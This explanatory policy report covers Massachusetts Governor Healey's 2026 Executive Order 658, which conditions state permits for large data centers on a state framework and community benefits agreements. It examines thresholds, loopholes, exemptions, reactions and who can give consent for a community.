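# Governor Healey's executive order on local consent to data centers in Massachusetts

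## How data centers are permitted, powered and taxed in Massachusetts

Governor Maura Healey signed Massachusetts Executive Order 658 on September 8, 2026. It requires state agencies to withhold permits from new data centers with a peak electricity demand above 25 megawatts unless the developer follows standards the state published in June and has a community benefits agreement, a binding contract promising specified benefits to the community around the project. The New Bedford Light's *Data centers subjected to local approvals under Healey order* quotes her summary of the rule: "Unless a community says yes to a data center, we're saying no." The order added a condition to permits that already existed. It came about four months after the state opened a tax break meant to attract data centers.

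### What a data center is and how much power it uses

A data center is a large facility that houses servers, data storage and networking equipment. Some companies run one for themselves. Others run colocation sites, where many tenants rent space for their own machines. The biggest are hyperscale campuses, which developers build for a single cloud or AI company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

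Data center servers run day and night and give off heat, so a site also needs cooling equipment, often a lot of water, and backup power for when the grid fails. Only part of a site's electricity reaches the chips, and most of the rest goes to cooling.

Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, attributes the growth in demand to generative AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage. The University of Florida, citing figures from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, reports that the average data center used 25 megawatts in 2020, while those entering service in 2025 averaged nearly 80.

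A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and one megawatt drawn for an hour is one megawatt-hour. Josh Ryor, the state's assistant secretary of energy, equated one megawatt with a 300-unit apartment building in a presentation that CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, obtained. The Electric Power Research Institute equates 100 megawatts with about 80,000 homes, or 800 homes per megawatt, according to News From The States. The two figures probably differ because one counts peak use and the other average use. Either way, 25 megawatts is the demand of a town, equal to 7,500 apartments by Ryor's measure or 20,000 homes by the institute's. Westfield, a city of about 40,000 people, peaks at 85 megawatts, its utility's general manager told The Shoestring (2025), a news site in western Massachusetts.

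### Who decides on a large building

Massachusetts has no single license for data centers. A developer needs approvals from the host city or town and from several state bodies, most of which review only one kind of impact.

| Body | What it decides | When a data center needs it |
|---|---|---|
| City or town | Zoning, special permits, site plans, building permits, traffic and noise rules | Always, in some combination |
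| Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) | Air approval for fuel-burning equipment; permits for large water withdrawals | Air: usually, because of diesel backup generators. Water: if the site draws enough from its own sources |
| Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act (MEPA) Office | Review of environmental impacts before state agencies act | If the project needs state action and exceeds set size thresholds |
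| Energy Facilities Siting Board | Approval of large energy facilities | If the site has its own power plant above 25 megawatts |

The June *Healey-Driscoll Administration Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development* listed most of these requirements, and the order turned the statement's standards into permit conditions.

The municipality usually has the broadest say, but its power depends on its zoning code, which lists the uses allowed in each district. Where the code allows a use "by right", a developer who meets the written rules can build even if neighbors object. Where the code requires a special permit, a local board judges each proposal and may attach conditions or refuse, though the developer can challenge a refusal in court. In the late summer of 2026, Mayor Jon Mitchell asked the New Bedford City Council to ban data centers, telling it that the city's code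 allows them by right in certain areas. The municipal text *Draft Data Centers Ordinance* requires a special permit from the planning board, as well as site plan review, in every district that allows data centers. Even before Healey signed the order, a community with rules like these could refuse a data center, but one with by-right zoning could do so only if it changed its code in time.

Air approval matters for data centers because of their backup generators, which are diesel engines at most large sites. The federal Clean Air Act requires every state to check whether a new or modified facility would break air quality standards. Massachusetts does this by requiring owners of certain kinds of equipment to get written approval of their plans, according to MassDEP's *Plan Approval Overview*.

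The Markley Group, whose data center in Lowell is the subject of a long dispute with its neighbors, applied in April 2025 to install eight new generators of 3,000 kilowatts each and to operate 27 in all, along with 16 cooling towers, according to the residents' complaint published by the Conservation Law Foundation (2026), an environmental advocacy group. The new generators would total 24 megawatts. MassDEP's *Public Notice* (2025) classified the application as "non-major", so a plant of this size does not count as a major source of pollution under the state's rules. Opponents of an air permit can appeal to a quasi-judicial office inside the department, whose presiding officers advise the commissioner. MassDEP's *In the Matter of The Markley Group, LLC* is the recommended decision from one such appeal.

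A data center that buys its power from the grid and its water from the town may need little from the state apart from this air approval. A governor's instruction to withhold state permits therefore gets much of its practical force from the fact that the diesel engines need this approval.

The Siting Board, an independent agency that holds court-like proceedings on large energy infrastructure, reviews a data center only if the developer also builds a power plant big enough to qualify. A 2024 climate law widened the board's powers over clean energy. According to a Commonwealth of Massachusetts report on the law, the board will issue a single consolidated permit for a large clean energy facility that includes local approvals. Most of these provisions took effect on March 1, 2026. They cover generation, storage and power lines, so a town could lose its separate say over a large solar plant beside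 a data center but keep its zoning power over the data center itself.

In a review under the Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act (MEPA), the developer studies and discloses the project's effects. The review does not grant a permit, but state agencies wait for it to finish before issuing theirs.

A permit does not guarantee a supply of electricity. *Data Centers in Massachusetts and New England* (Madden, 2026), a law firm's note for builders, warns that power availability and the utility's timing may affect a project's schedule as much as design or financing. ISO New England, which operates the regional grid, has begun to include data centers in its demand forecasts.

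### Why the state has few large data centers

Counts of the state's data centers range from 8 to 58, mostly because sources define a data center differently. Baxtel's *Massachusetts Data Center Market*, a directory from a data center research company, listed 58 facilities in November 2026, with a combined 170 megawatts. Cleanview's *Data centers in Massachusetts* (2026), a tracker built from permits and utility filings, listed eight operating, none under construction and three planned. Cleanview counts whole buildings, while a directory may count several rooms in one building separately, and Cleanview focuses less on small sites. Its list of operating campuses also omits both of Markley's sites, so eight may be too low.

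Figures from Baxtel and Cleanview both show that Massachusetts has a small data center industry. Baxtel's figures average about three megawatts per facility. The largest, according to The Shoestring, is a 30-megawatt Markley site in Boston's financial district. It is probably the only one operating above the order's 25-megawatt threshold, because Baxtel lists the next-largest provider at 22 megawatts across four sites. Cleanview tracks 10 campuses in Massachusetts, compared with 253 in Virginia and 263 in Texas.

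Electricity prices explain a good part of this. Commercial customers in Massachusetts pay about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a national average of 15, according to federal figures cited in *Bracing for the data center boom* (Klein, 2026). The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) lists the national commercial average as 14.47 cents in August 2026. Across all types of customer, Massachusetts averaged 26.42 cents that month, second only to California in the contiguous United States.

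A data center drawing a steady 25 megawatts uses 219,000 megawatt-hours a year, so an extra nine cents per kilowatt-hour would add nearly $20 million to its annual bill. This estimate is rough and probably high, since very large customers tend to pay less than the commercial average.

Land is the other obstacle. Klein puts the state's land prices, like its electricity prices, among the highest in the country, and big parcels are scarce. Derek Santos, who directs New Bedford's economic development council, told The New Bedford Light that the city has no parcel close to the size a modern data center needs. He said the site of the city's planned manufacturing campus, which includes 95 acres of former golf course, is only a third of the necessary size.

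The governor's office says Massachusetts offers data centers a cool climate, which makes cooling cheaper, and nearby biotechnology, finance and defense firms that benefit when data arrives with little delay. For years these advantages were not enough to attract a hyperscale campus, and the regional grid operator expected only about 400 megawatts of new data center demand in all of New England by 2040.

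A single proposal has since made that forecast look low. In November 2026 the Kraft Group, the holding company of the family that owns the New England Patriots, proposed a ten-building campus in the town of Sutton. It would cost about $16 billion and draw roughly 900 megawatts, according to Savage (2026), whose article *‘I will leave’* also reports residents' objections. That is more than five times the combined capacity of every facility in Baxtel's directory.

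### From a tax exemption to a pause

State policy at first aimed to overcome these disadvantages. On November 20, 2024 Healey signed an economic development law that set aside $100 million for the Massachusetts AI Hub, a state initiative to build up the AI industry. The same law created a sales and use tax exemption for data centers. Massachusetts Executive Office of Economic Development's *Massachusetts Qualified Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption* sets out the terms. The exemption lasts 20 years and covers equipment, software, electricity and construction costs. To qualify, an owner or operator must:

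- have at least 100,000 square feet of data center buildings on one parcel or on adjoining parcels;
- create or maintain at least 100 jobs in Massachusetts within five years;
- invest at least $50 million within ten years.

At the state's 6.25 percent sales tax rate, the exemption saves about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity priced at 24 cents, or a sixth of the gap between the state's price and the national average. It saves more on servers, which are expensive and need replacing every few years. A local development official estimated that the developers of a proposed but now stalled campus in Westfield could save up to $30 million a year.

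The exemption took about 18 months to open, and the politics changed in the meantime. In December 2025 Ryor met environmental groups to discuss data centers. In his slides, he described the tax break as "among the broadest in the nation" and warned that data centers could raise the state's peak electricity demand by 25 percent. In March 2026 Lowell's city council voted for the state's first moratorium on new data centers. "We need data centers," Healey said early in 2026, adding that they would have to create their own power and pay for it.

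The state nonetheless began taking applications for the tax incentive in May. Eric Paley, Healey's secretary of economic development, told CommonWealth Beacon that the incentives were "pretty strong" and that the state was prepared to invest in AI infrastructure. On June 25, Healey announced that the state would accept no more applications until it had stronger protections for residents and communities, according to *Governor Healey Halts Data Center Tax Incentive and Calls for Strict Guardrails* (Massachusetts governor's office, 2026). She published the new standards for developers the same day.

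By not accepting applications for the sales and use tax exemption, the state avoids a deadline in the law. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Qualified Data Center Purchases Now Eligible for Massachusetts Sales and Use Tax* (2025), explains that the secretary has 60 days to rule on a completed application, after which the application counts as approved. The exemption remains law because only the Legislature can repeal it. When reporters asked in September when applications would resume, Healey did not answer directly.

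"The sales tax exemption was not my idea," Healey said, pointing to the Legislature, which had put it into a bill she signed. The exemption did come from the Legislature, where Representative Michael Finn, a Democrat whose district includes Westfield, led the push for it with the Westfield project in mind. He told CommonWealth Beacon that he had no regrets. But Healey's own administration wrote the regulations, opened the program and promoted it, so the change between May and June was hers.

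The order of September 8 went further than the pause because it also applies to developers who don't seek a tax break. An executive order is a governor's written instruction to executive branch agencies. The Massachusetts Trial Court Law Libraries (2013) trace the power to issue one partly to the governor's duties under the state constitution, such as commanding the state's armed forces, and partly to authority the Legislature delegates in particular statutes. A governor can use an executive order to direct how agencies use their discretion, but not to amend a statute. In *No. 658*, published by the Massachusetts governor's office, Healey invoked only the constitutional clause that establishes the office of governor. The order needed no vote of the Legislature and took effect as soon as she signed it, according to *Governor Healey Issues Executive Order Establishing New Requirements for Data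 Centers*, a client note from the law firm Pierce Atwood.

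## What Executive Order 658 requires

The order's main rule is in Section 1, which tells state agencies not to issue any permit or authorization for a covered project until the developer has met two conditions. A covered project is a new data center with peak demand above 25 megawatts, or an expansion that adds more than 25. The developer must:

- show that the project conforms to the Statement of Expectations that Healey published in June, which the order calls the framework;
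- submit a community benefits agreement with "key stakeholders", the state's term for the residents, local groups, officials and others whom a developer has to engage.

The state's Office of Environmental Justice and Equity alone decides whether the agreement meets state guidelines, according to Pierce Atwood. The Massachusetts Municipal Association, which represents the state's local governments, lists MassDEP, the Siting Board and the MEPA Office among the agencies that must withhold permits.

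Accounts of the order differ on when a developer needs the agreement. GBH's *Data centers will be subjected to local approvals under Healey order* (2026) says the developer needs it before state permitting can begin. The law firm Pierce Atwood describes a bar only on issuing permits, which would let a developer save time by negotiating with the community while an agency reviews the application.

The order also bans non-disclosure agreements between state agencies and data centers. Such agreements can keep a company's name or a project's size from the public while officials negotiate. The ban does not cover cities and towns. The framework advises them to avoid these agreements, but a mayor can still sign one. This is a weakness in an order that relies on local consent, because residents cannot easily judge a deal if their officials have promised to keep parts of it secret.

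### Duties and deadlines for state agencies

Most of the order's other sections assign work to state agencies, especially MassDEP and its parent body, the Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs. The table is based on Pierce Atwood's summary.

| Section | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agencies withhold permits until the developer meets both conditions | In force since September 8, 2026 |
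| 2 | The same agencies amend their regulations to match the framework, within their existing powers | |
| 5 | MassDEP writes protocols on clean electricity and sets a fee for data centers that fall short | Fee due by December 31, 2026 |
| 6 | MassDEP and the energy and environment office evaluate covered projects' greenhouse gas emissions | |
| 7 | MassDEP writes protocols that require covered projects to protect water quality and quantity | |
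| 8 | The energy and environment office issues guidance on annual reporting by operating data centers | |
| 9 | The same office publishes a guide for municipalities | December 31, 2026 |
| 10 | All agencies help carry out the order, including by answering municipalities' questions about proposed data centers | |
| 11 | All agencies encourage responsible labor practices | |
| 12 | The governor receives an annual report | From September 2027 |
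| 14 | Nothing in the order requires an action that conflicts with state or federal law | |

These duties vary in strength. The water protocols will bind developers, but a developer can comply by showing that a project meets the water, wastewater and stormwater rules that already apply to it. The agencies must evaluate emissions, but the order does not cap them. TaiyangNews' *Massachusetts Sets Clean Energy Rules For Data Centers* (2026) describes this evaluation as part of the state's Clean Energy and Climate Plan.

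The labor section is the weakest because it only requires agencies to "encourage" local hiring, workforce training, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements. Project labor agreements are contracts with unions that set pay and conditions before construction starts.

*Massachusetts Establishes New Framework for Data Center Development*, a note from another law firm, Mintz, also describes an interagency process to coordinate permitting. That could spare a developer from proving the same thing separately to MassDEP and the Siting Board.

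When Healey signed the order, most of the rules on how developers must comply did not yet exist. Pierce Atwood mentions no deadline for the new regulations, the water protocols or the reporting guidance.

The municipal guide does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Healey's administration had promised one in June, without a date. The order added the deadline and a long list of groups for the agencies to consult, including municipalities, utilities, unions, environmental justice groups, businesses and the Attorney General's Office. The guide is meant to help residents and local officials evaluate proposals and deal with developers. On December 4 Klein reported that towns were rushing to draft their own rules, so some will have made their main choices before they can read the guide.

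### What the framework asks of a project

Healey wrote in the preamble to the order's official text, *Establishing Requirements for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations in Massachusetts* (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, 2026), that residents and businesses should not bear the costs of data centers and should share in the benefits. The framework details that aim under eight headings.

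| Heading | What a project should achieve | Examples of how |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Obtain its own energy without raising wholesale prices or emissions | Bring or fund clean generation equal to 100 percent of demand |
| Efficiency and flexibility | Avoid adding stress to the grid | Cut electricity use when the grid is strained; install solar panels and batteries |
| Air quality and health | Avoid exposing neighbors to more harmful pollution | Replace diesel backup where technically feasible; reduce noise |
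| Water | Avoid causing scarcity or raising other users' costs | Reuse cooling water; pay for infrastructure upgrades |
| Labor | Support high-quality jobs and training | Sign project labor agreements; hire locally |
| Community benefit and engagement | Give the host community a meaningful role and a share of the value | Negotiate a community benefits agreement; go beyond required mitigation |
| Local economy | Bring economic development that outlasts construction | Use Massachusetts suppliers; avoid land set aside for other priorities |
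| Transparency | Give agencies and communities the information they need to decide | Disclose size, expected expansion, energy and water use, and jobs |

The firmest wording is in a list of outcomes before the eight headings: the project bears the full cost of its energy supply and any grid upgrades it needs, gets its energy from clean sources, and does not compromise the water supply of its host community or neighboring ones, particularly in a drought. The language under the headings is looser. Each section opens with what data centers "should" do and then lists possible actions, nearly always after the words "for example".

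None of the eight headings sets a limit on decibels, gallons or tons of pollution. The only numerical target, 100 percent clean energy, is given as an example. The order makes two of the framework's examples compulsory. Section 5 requires data centers either to procure enough new clean electricity to match their annual use or to pay a fee, and Section 1 requires the community benefits agreement. Agencies have to decide what counts as conforming for most of the rest.

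A MassDEP official could use the same paragraph of the framework to refuse an application for diesel generators or to approve it with better exhaust filters. The paragraph says neighbors "should not experience increased exposure to harmful air pollutants", which, read literally, would rule out almost any new diesel engine near homes. But the next sentence tells data centers to "minimize or mitigate" their pollution, and gives cleaner backup power as one example.

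The framework is vague because the Massachusetts governor's office introduced it in June as a guide to responsible practice, with "explicit expectations" only for developers who wanted the sales tax exemption. The state said it had consulted community organizations, environmental advocates and labor groups on the text. Broad goals with a menu of options suit a guide, but they work less well as a test that a project must pass to get a permit. Some of the goals also need new legislation, according to the framework.

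### How a 60-megawatt project would proceed

Suppose a company wants to build a 60-megawatt commercial data center that runs on grid power and town water, with diesel generators for backup. Its path would look roughly like this:

1. **Local approvals.** The company applies for whatever zoning and building approvals the host city or town requires. The framework supplements local rules and does not replace them.
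2. **Engagement.** It meets residents, local groups and officials. Before it files a benefits agreement, it must consult the Environmental Justice Office to confirm that it carried out "meaningful engagement", according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association.
3. **The agreement.** It negotiates and submits a community benefits agreement, and the office decides whether the agreement meets state guidelines.
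4. **The framework.** It shows the permitting agencies how the project conforms. This would probably mean documents on grid costs, clean energy, water capacity, noise, air pollution and hiring.
5. **State review and permits.** If the project is large enough to need a MEPA review, the company completes one. MassDEP can then approve the generators. The Siting Board has no role, because the site has no power plant of its own.
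6. **Operation.** Each year the company matches its electricity use with new clean generation or pays the fee, and reports on its operations. At a constant 60 megawatts it would use 525,600 megawatt-hours a year.

If negotiations fail at the third step, MassDEP must withhold its approval, and the company cannot install its generators. The company might then redesign the site without diesel engines. The framework encourages solar panels and batteries as alternatives, and a grid-powered data center with battery backup and town water might not need any state permit that the agencies could withhold.

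A developer would need a strong reason to use storage instead of diesel engines for backup. Supplying 60 megawatts through a one-day outage would take 1,440 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost far more than the engines. A company could accept shorter backup, but customers who rent space in a data center usually expect it to stay on.

### What falls outside the order

A new 24-megawatt data center falls just below the threshold, so it needs no benefits agreement, and state agencies handle it as they did before September 8.

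A 20-megawatt expansion also does not trigger the conditions, because the order measures an expansion by the demand it adds. The 30-megawatt Markley site in Boston could therefore grow to 50 megawatts without meeting them. An alternative reading would compare the enlarged site's total demand with the 25-megawatt threshold. Almost any addition to a site that size would then fall under the order, and the separate test for expansions would have little purpose.

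By the same arithmetic, a company might avoid the order by opening a 20-megawatt data center and later adding 20 megawatts twice, reaching 60 megawatts without any single phase crossing the threshold. Neither Pierce Atwood nor Mintz mentions a rule that adds phases together. An agency could still decide that three planned phases are one project, especially if the company has asked its utility for 60 megawatts.

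The framework calls for disclosures that would expose such a plan, including any expected expansion and whether the data center has requested more than one grid connection. But a company has to make those disclosures to get a permit only if its project already counts as covered, so they may come too late to help.

Another proposed definition would close much of this gap. *Senate No. 3213* (2026), an amendment that Senator Vanna Howard of Lowell offered in July, applies to a data center whose peak demand is at least 20 megawatts, either in the past 12 monthly bills or in a forecast of the next 12. The threshold applies to the whole facility, so the amendment would cover the 24-megawatt project and the first phase of the 60-megawatt one. A company that started with 15 megawatts could still avoid it for a while, because the forecast extends only a year ahead.

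Phasing is a realistic tactic only for mid-sized sites. The buildings on the Kraft Group's proposed campus in Sutton would average about 90 megawatts each, so even one would far exceed the threshold. To stay under it, the company would have to add the campus's 900 megawatts in at least 36 steps.

The order exempts some large projects because of who runs them or what they are for. Mintz lists certain facilities associated with accredited colleges and universities, medical care institutions, academic research and state-sponsored programs, and calls the exemptions "narrowly tailored". The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, a partnership between the state and research universities that dates from 2008, is an obvious candidate for exemption. MassTech, a state technology agency, reports that Northeastern University is investing with the state and the center's members in a shared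 computing project for AI research. A commercial data center that rents some of its servers to a hospital would have a much weaker claim to an exemption.

The order takes its definition of a data center from the state's sales tax exemption regulation, which separately defines the "Qualified Data Center" eligible for the exemption. A project could therefore have too little floor area or too few employees to qualify for the exemption and still need a community benefits agreement because of its electricity demand.

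### Projects already in progress

Healey said at her press conference that the order would apply only prospectively. Pierce Atwood considers it unclear what that limit means in practice. The order applies to data centers built or expanded after its adoption, but it relies mainly on denying permits, which a project may receive long before construction or in the middle of it.

A developer who had not applied for any state permit by September 8 must meet the order's conditions. Boston 25 News reported that the stalled Westfield project was in this position and would need a benefits agreement if it went ahead. Data centers already in operation can keep running because the order revokes nothing.

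It is less clear whether a project with an application on file on September 8 needs an agreement. It does if "prospectively" refers to construction, because building has not begun. If the word refers to applications, the developer can finish under the old rules. GBH's report that "pending data centers" would need agreements supports the stricter reading, but that phrase could also mean projects that were only proposals.

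The order is also unclear about a developer who already holds an air approval and later needs a water permit. Section 1 covers "any permit or authorization", so the agency would seem bound to withhold the water permit. The developer would argue that the project started before the order. Massachusetts has so few large projects that the state may be able to settle such cases individually, though a written cutoff date would have avoided the problem.

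### How people received the order

Few of the people reporters quoted opposed the order, even among those who want more data centers. "We support data centers," said Frank Callahan, leader of the 75,000-worker Massachusetts Building Trades Union, arguing that the state's biotechnology, education and medical industries need them. Dan Dolan, president of the New England Power Generators Association, wanted the state to "lay the groundwork" for siting and powering them responsibly. Both reactions appeared in WHDH's *Healey signs order requiring data centers to receive local approval* (2026). Neither man represents the companies that would have to comply. In Bloomberg's *Massachusetts Will Require New Data Centers to Use Clean Energy*, Ryan and Chediak (2026) called the order "a significant hurdle to additional development".

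The Massachusetts Municipal Association explained the order to its members without endorsing or criticizing it. Some local officials wanted more protection than the order offers. New Bedford's mayor asked for a citywide ban on data centers the month Healey signed it, and towns in western Massachusetts were still writing their own restrictions in December. They had good reason to, since the order alone gives a town no new protection against a 24-megawatt project.

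Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor in the November election, did not attack local consent. "I would always let a local community have input," he told Boston 25 News. He disagreed with Healey about energy supply. According to The New Bedford Light, Minogue said in January that Massachusetts had 39 data centers and Virginia had 665, and argued that Massachusetts lacked the power for data centers, factories and hospitals. He called for gas pipelines and nuclear energy. Healey said she supported "all of the above" on energy sources.

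Environmental groups welcomed the order and asked for more:

- **Existing harms.** Conservation Law Foundation's *Healey Executive Order Strengthens Data Center Safeguards, but Gaps Remain* (2026) called it a step in the right direction that does nothing for people who already live beside a data center, as in Lowell.
- **Combined pollution.** Union of Concerned Scientists' *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill* argued that the state should also require cumulative impact analyses, which add a project's pollution to what a neighborhood already bears. The framework lists a state mapping tool for this purpose, but only as an example.
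- **Overall strength.** Tyndal (2026), in *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts*, an opinion article, called the order an important step but considered its safeguards insufficient.

Healey has also said she wants Massachusetts to be a "global leader" in applied AI, the use of AI in fields such as medicine and finance. Adame (2026) reported for GBH in *AI experts say Healey’s order restricting data center construction in Mass* that AI experts thought the restrictions made sense. One of them thought it was too early to know whether the order would conflict with the plan to make the state an AI hub.

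The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. A Boston company that develops medical software with AI can rent computing power from a data center in Virginia, and the exemptions protect at least some university and state computing projects. Callahan's argument is stronger for firms that need data with very little delay, because distance adds delay. Even those firms may be able to use data centers below 25 megawatts, a group that includes nearly all of the state's existing ones.

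There was also little investment for the order to drive away. GBH's *Healey slams brakes on data center tax incentives* (2026) reports that no developer had applied for the tax exemption by the time Healey paused it in June. Healey said in September that she wanted to act before interest picked up. When a reporter asked why Massachusetts was not considering a moratorium, as 15 other states were, she replied that it was important to "have rules in place". The Kraft Group proposed its campus in Sutton two months later, after the rules had taken effect.

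## The community benefits agreement and who can consent for a community

Healey's promise to refuse any data center that a community has not accepted depends on the community benefits agreement. State agencies have to withhold their permits if nobody will sign one, but whether this gives the community a veto depends on who can sign. The agreement has to be with "key stakeholders", who include neighboring tenants as well as the mayor. Neither Pierce Atwood's summary of the order nor the state's standards for these agreements specifies whose signature is enough.

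The Environmental Justice Office, part of the Massachusetts Executive Office of Energy and Environmental Affairs, published the standards in March 2026 as *Standards and Guidelines for Community Benefit Plans and Community Benefit Agreements*. The 2024 climate law required the office to write them for clean energy projects that the state wants more of, such as solar farms, batteries and power lines. Six months after publication, the order applied them to data centers, so data center developers now have to meet standards written for those projects.

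### Plans, agreements and mitigation

A developer can make promises to a community in a plan or in an agreement, and only the agreement is binding. Both are separate from mitigation, which deals with the harm a project causes.

| | Community benefit plan | Community benefits agreement | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | The developer's account of its engagement and the benefits it proposes | A negotiated contract that lists specific benefits | Steps to avoid or reduce a project's harm |
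| Binding | No | Yes, in court | Yes, once it is a permit condition |
| Who enforces it | No one | Whoever signed it | The body that issued the permit |
| Data center example | A stated aim of hiring locally | Money for a library's solar panels, with a penalty for missing the deadline | Exhaust filters on diesel generators |

The office wants developers to provide benefits in addition to mitigation. Otherwise, a developer could count exhaust filters it already has to install as a community benefit.

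The standards suggest a wide range of benefits, all of them optional:

- **Jobs:** a guaranteed share of construction work for local people, for instance 30 to 50 percent, and money for apprenticeships.
- **Energy:** efficiency upgrades for homes, or solar panels and batteries on a public building.
- **Health:** air and water monitors that publish their readings in real time.
- **Infrastructure:** better roads, drainage or broadband.
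- **Oversight:** a paid community advisory committee with the power to make decisions.

Job promises are worth less from a data center than from most projects of its size, because few people work there after construction. In other agreements, developers have guaranteed the appraised value of nearby homes as of a set date. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) suggests that communities could adapt these property value guarantees for data centers. Such a guarantee could matter more to the neighbors of a noisy site than a hiring target.

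For each promise, the office asks for a budget, a deadline, a responsible party, a way to measure progress and a plan for what happens if the developer misses a milestone. It also recommends remedies such as financial penalties or money held in escrow that the developer gets back only as it keeps its promises.

The signatories have to enforce the agreement themselves. The Siting Board treats an agreement as evidence of a project's benefits but "does not approve or enforce" it, according to the standards. A city that has signed can use its own enforcement powers, including penalties, but a neighborhood coalition would have to find a lawyer and sue. The order adds a state check on the agreement before permits are issued, but Pierce Atwood describes no state duty to check afterwards that the developer complied.

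### Whom a developer must engage, and how

The standards define key stakeholders as members of the public, including:

- local residents, and the owners, renters and businesses next to the site;
- public interest groups and community organizations in the vicinity that the project could affect;
- municipal officials, such as the mayor or town manager, council or select board members, and the chairs of the planning, zoning and conservation boards;
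- regional planning officials;
- tribal organizations.

An earlier version, published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, covered communities within one mile of a project. The March text instead covers communities "in the vicinity". This can include a family a mile and a half away that hears the cooling fans at night, but it also makes it easier for a developer to dispute who is covered.

The office then sets out seven steps for engaging these people:

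1. Identify the affected communities and the key stakeholders in them.
2. Write an engagement plan that covers outreach, languages, a timeline and support such as stipends or childcare.
3. Hold accessible public meetings before applying, and share early information about the project's likely effects.
4. Publish what people said and show how it changed the site, the design or the benefits.
5. Define the benefits together with the community, through an advisory committee if people ask for one.
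6. Keep meeting through construction and operation.
7. Report publicly on what the community raised and what the developer changed.

These steps require a developer to listen and respond, but none of them is a community vote. The office defines meaningful engagement as communication that "allows for community input to shape decision-making". That standard is demanding for a developer used to holding one public hearing, but a community could shape a project substantially and still not want it.

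The office advises that agreements be "primarily between project developers and community coalitions", with local government in a supporting role, providing facilitation, legal guidance and help with enforcement. The same document also encourages developers to sign with "municipalities, community representatives, and/or coalitions", so a city council can be a party too.

### A voluntary agreement becomes a condition

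Under the standards for energy projects, final approval "is not contingent on having" a community benefits agreement. A developer and a community can decide together not to pursue even a non-binding plan, perhaps because the project is small or the community lacks the capacity to work on one. If they want a contract, they can finish it after the review ends.

The order reverses this for large data centers, which cannot get state permits without an agreement.

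Under the order, a community can no longer decline to negotiate and still get the project. A small town with no staff to spare has a good reason to skip the process under the standards, but the order makes it negotiate some agreement or lose the data center, even if most residents want it.

The order also gives a state office the final decision. The office could reject a deal for vague promises even if the whole town supports it, or accept one that half the town opposes. Its standards contain few firm criteria, since nearly every instruction is a "should" and the examples are "illustrative, not prescriptive". They also tell developers to keep benefits proportional to a project's impacts, and note that clean energy facilities typically do less lasting harm than fossil fuel plants. That description doesn't fit a data center with dozens of diesel engines, so the office will have to decide what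 is proportional for an industry the standards weren't written for.

Explanations of the order differ on whom the community benefits agreement is with. Pierce Atwood says "with key stakeholders", the Massachusetts Municipal Association told its members that a data center needs an agreement "with the host community", and Mintz lists agreements "for impacted communities". At her press conference, Healey said that a developer has to get a community's support, which "typically would come from a community benefits agreement", The New Bedford Light reported. She was treating the signed agreement as proof of consent. Three hypothetical cases show how that could go wrong.

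### If the council refuses and a coalition signs

Suppose a city council votes against a 60-megawatt data center, but a coalition of residents, a church and a union local signs a $15 million agreement with the developer.

The order does not change the city's zoning powers. If the code requires a special permit for data centers, the city can stop the project by refusing one. If the code allows data centers by right, the council has no zoning decision to make, and its opposition matters only if the Environmental Justice Office decides that an agreement without the city is inadequate.

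The developer would have a good case that the agreement is enough. The standards define a community as more than "municipal governments or elected officials" and advise coalitions to lead. The NAACP's model contract, *Community Benefits Agreement Template*, has only two parties, a developer and a community coalition. The city would answer that council members are key stakeholders too, and that the governor promised to say no unless the community said yes.

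The standards don't specify how representative a coalition has to be. They set no minimum membership and require no election. *Powering Progress*, a guide from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, warns that it can be hard to tell whether a coalition represents the broader community or a select group. The office would probably be reluctant to overrule an elected council in the governor's name, but the texts allow it to, so a council would have a more reliable veto if it changed its zoning.

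### If the council signs over residents' objections

Now suppose the council wants the tax revenue and signs, while hundreds of residents near the site object.

The standards allow a local government body to represent the community in an agreement, so the council's signature could be enough. The residents' best argument would be that the developer had not carried out the meaningful engagement the order requires, which they could raise with the Environmental Justice Office.

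Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed an agreement with three data center developers in late 2025. A local group, Lancaster Stands Up, reported that it received a version of the text only two days before the city council voted, according to Columbia Law School. A Massachusetts developer that shared an agreement so late would have trouble showing that it had defined the benefits together with the community.

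A more careful developer could satisfy the office and leave the residents just as unhappy. It could hold a year of meetings, publish every complaint, move the generators to the far side of the site and then sign with the council. The residents would have had a say in the project but no power to stop it. Unlike the state's casino law, the standards do not require a referendum.

In return for benefits, a community usually promises to support a project or at least not to oppose it, which can include a promise not to sue. A contract binds only those who sign it, so if a city makes that promise, neighbors who didn't sign could still challenge the permits.

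A World Resources Institute proposal would reduce both problems by having an independently elected community board negotiate over the largest projects as an equal with the developer and the local government. *CBAs*, a set of policy recommendations from AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, recommends making the people most directly affected the "primary voices". Massachusetts could adopt either idea by revising the standards, without a new order.

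### If the neighboring town bears the harm

The hardest case is a data center at the edge of its host town, with the nearest homes 300 yards away, across the town line and downwind of the generators. The host town signs the agreement and collects the property tax, while the neighboring town gets the noise and exhaust.

The framework gives neighboring communities some protection. It states that "host and neighboring communities" should not bear unfunded infrastructure costs or environmental and health impacts, and it calls for engagement with neighboring municipalities. The definition of key stakeholders is not limited to the host town, and the first engagement step is to identify all the affected communities in the area. A developer who ignored homes across the town line would risk failing both of the order's conditions.

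It is much less clear whether the neighboring town has to sign anything or receive any money. The Municipal Association reads the order as requiring an agreement with the host community, which would exclude neighbors, while Mintz's wording refers to impacted communities, which would include them. The framework gives some support to both readings because it calls for protecting neighboring communities but ties benefits to the host's needs. The standards call for a single coordinated plan across municipalities only for linear infrastructure, such as power lines.

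A neighboring town has no zoning power over land outside its borders, so it depends on the state more than anyone else does. A rule based on distance would help. In 2025, Memphis passed an ordinance that directs 25 percent of the property tax from AI data centers to public projects within five miles of them, according to the World Resources Institute. Massachusetts would have to find a way to share such revenue across town lines.

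### What a right of refusal is worth

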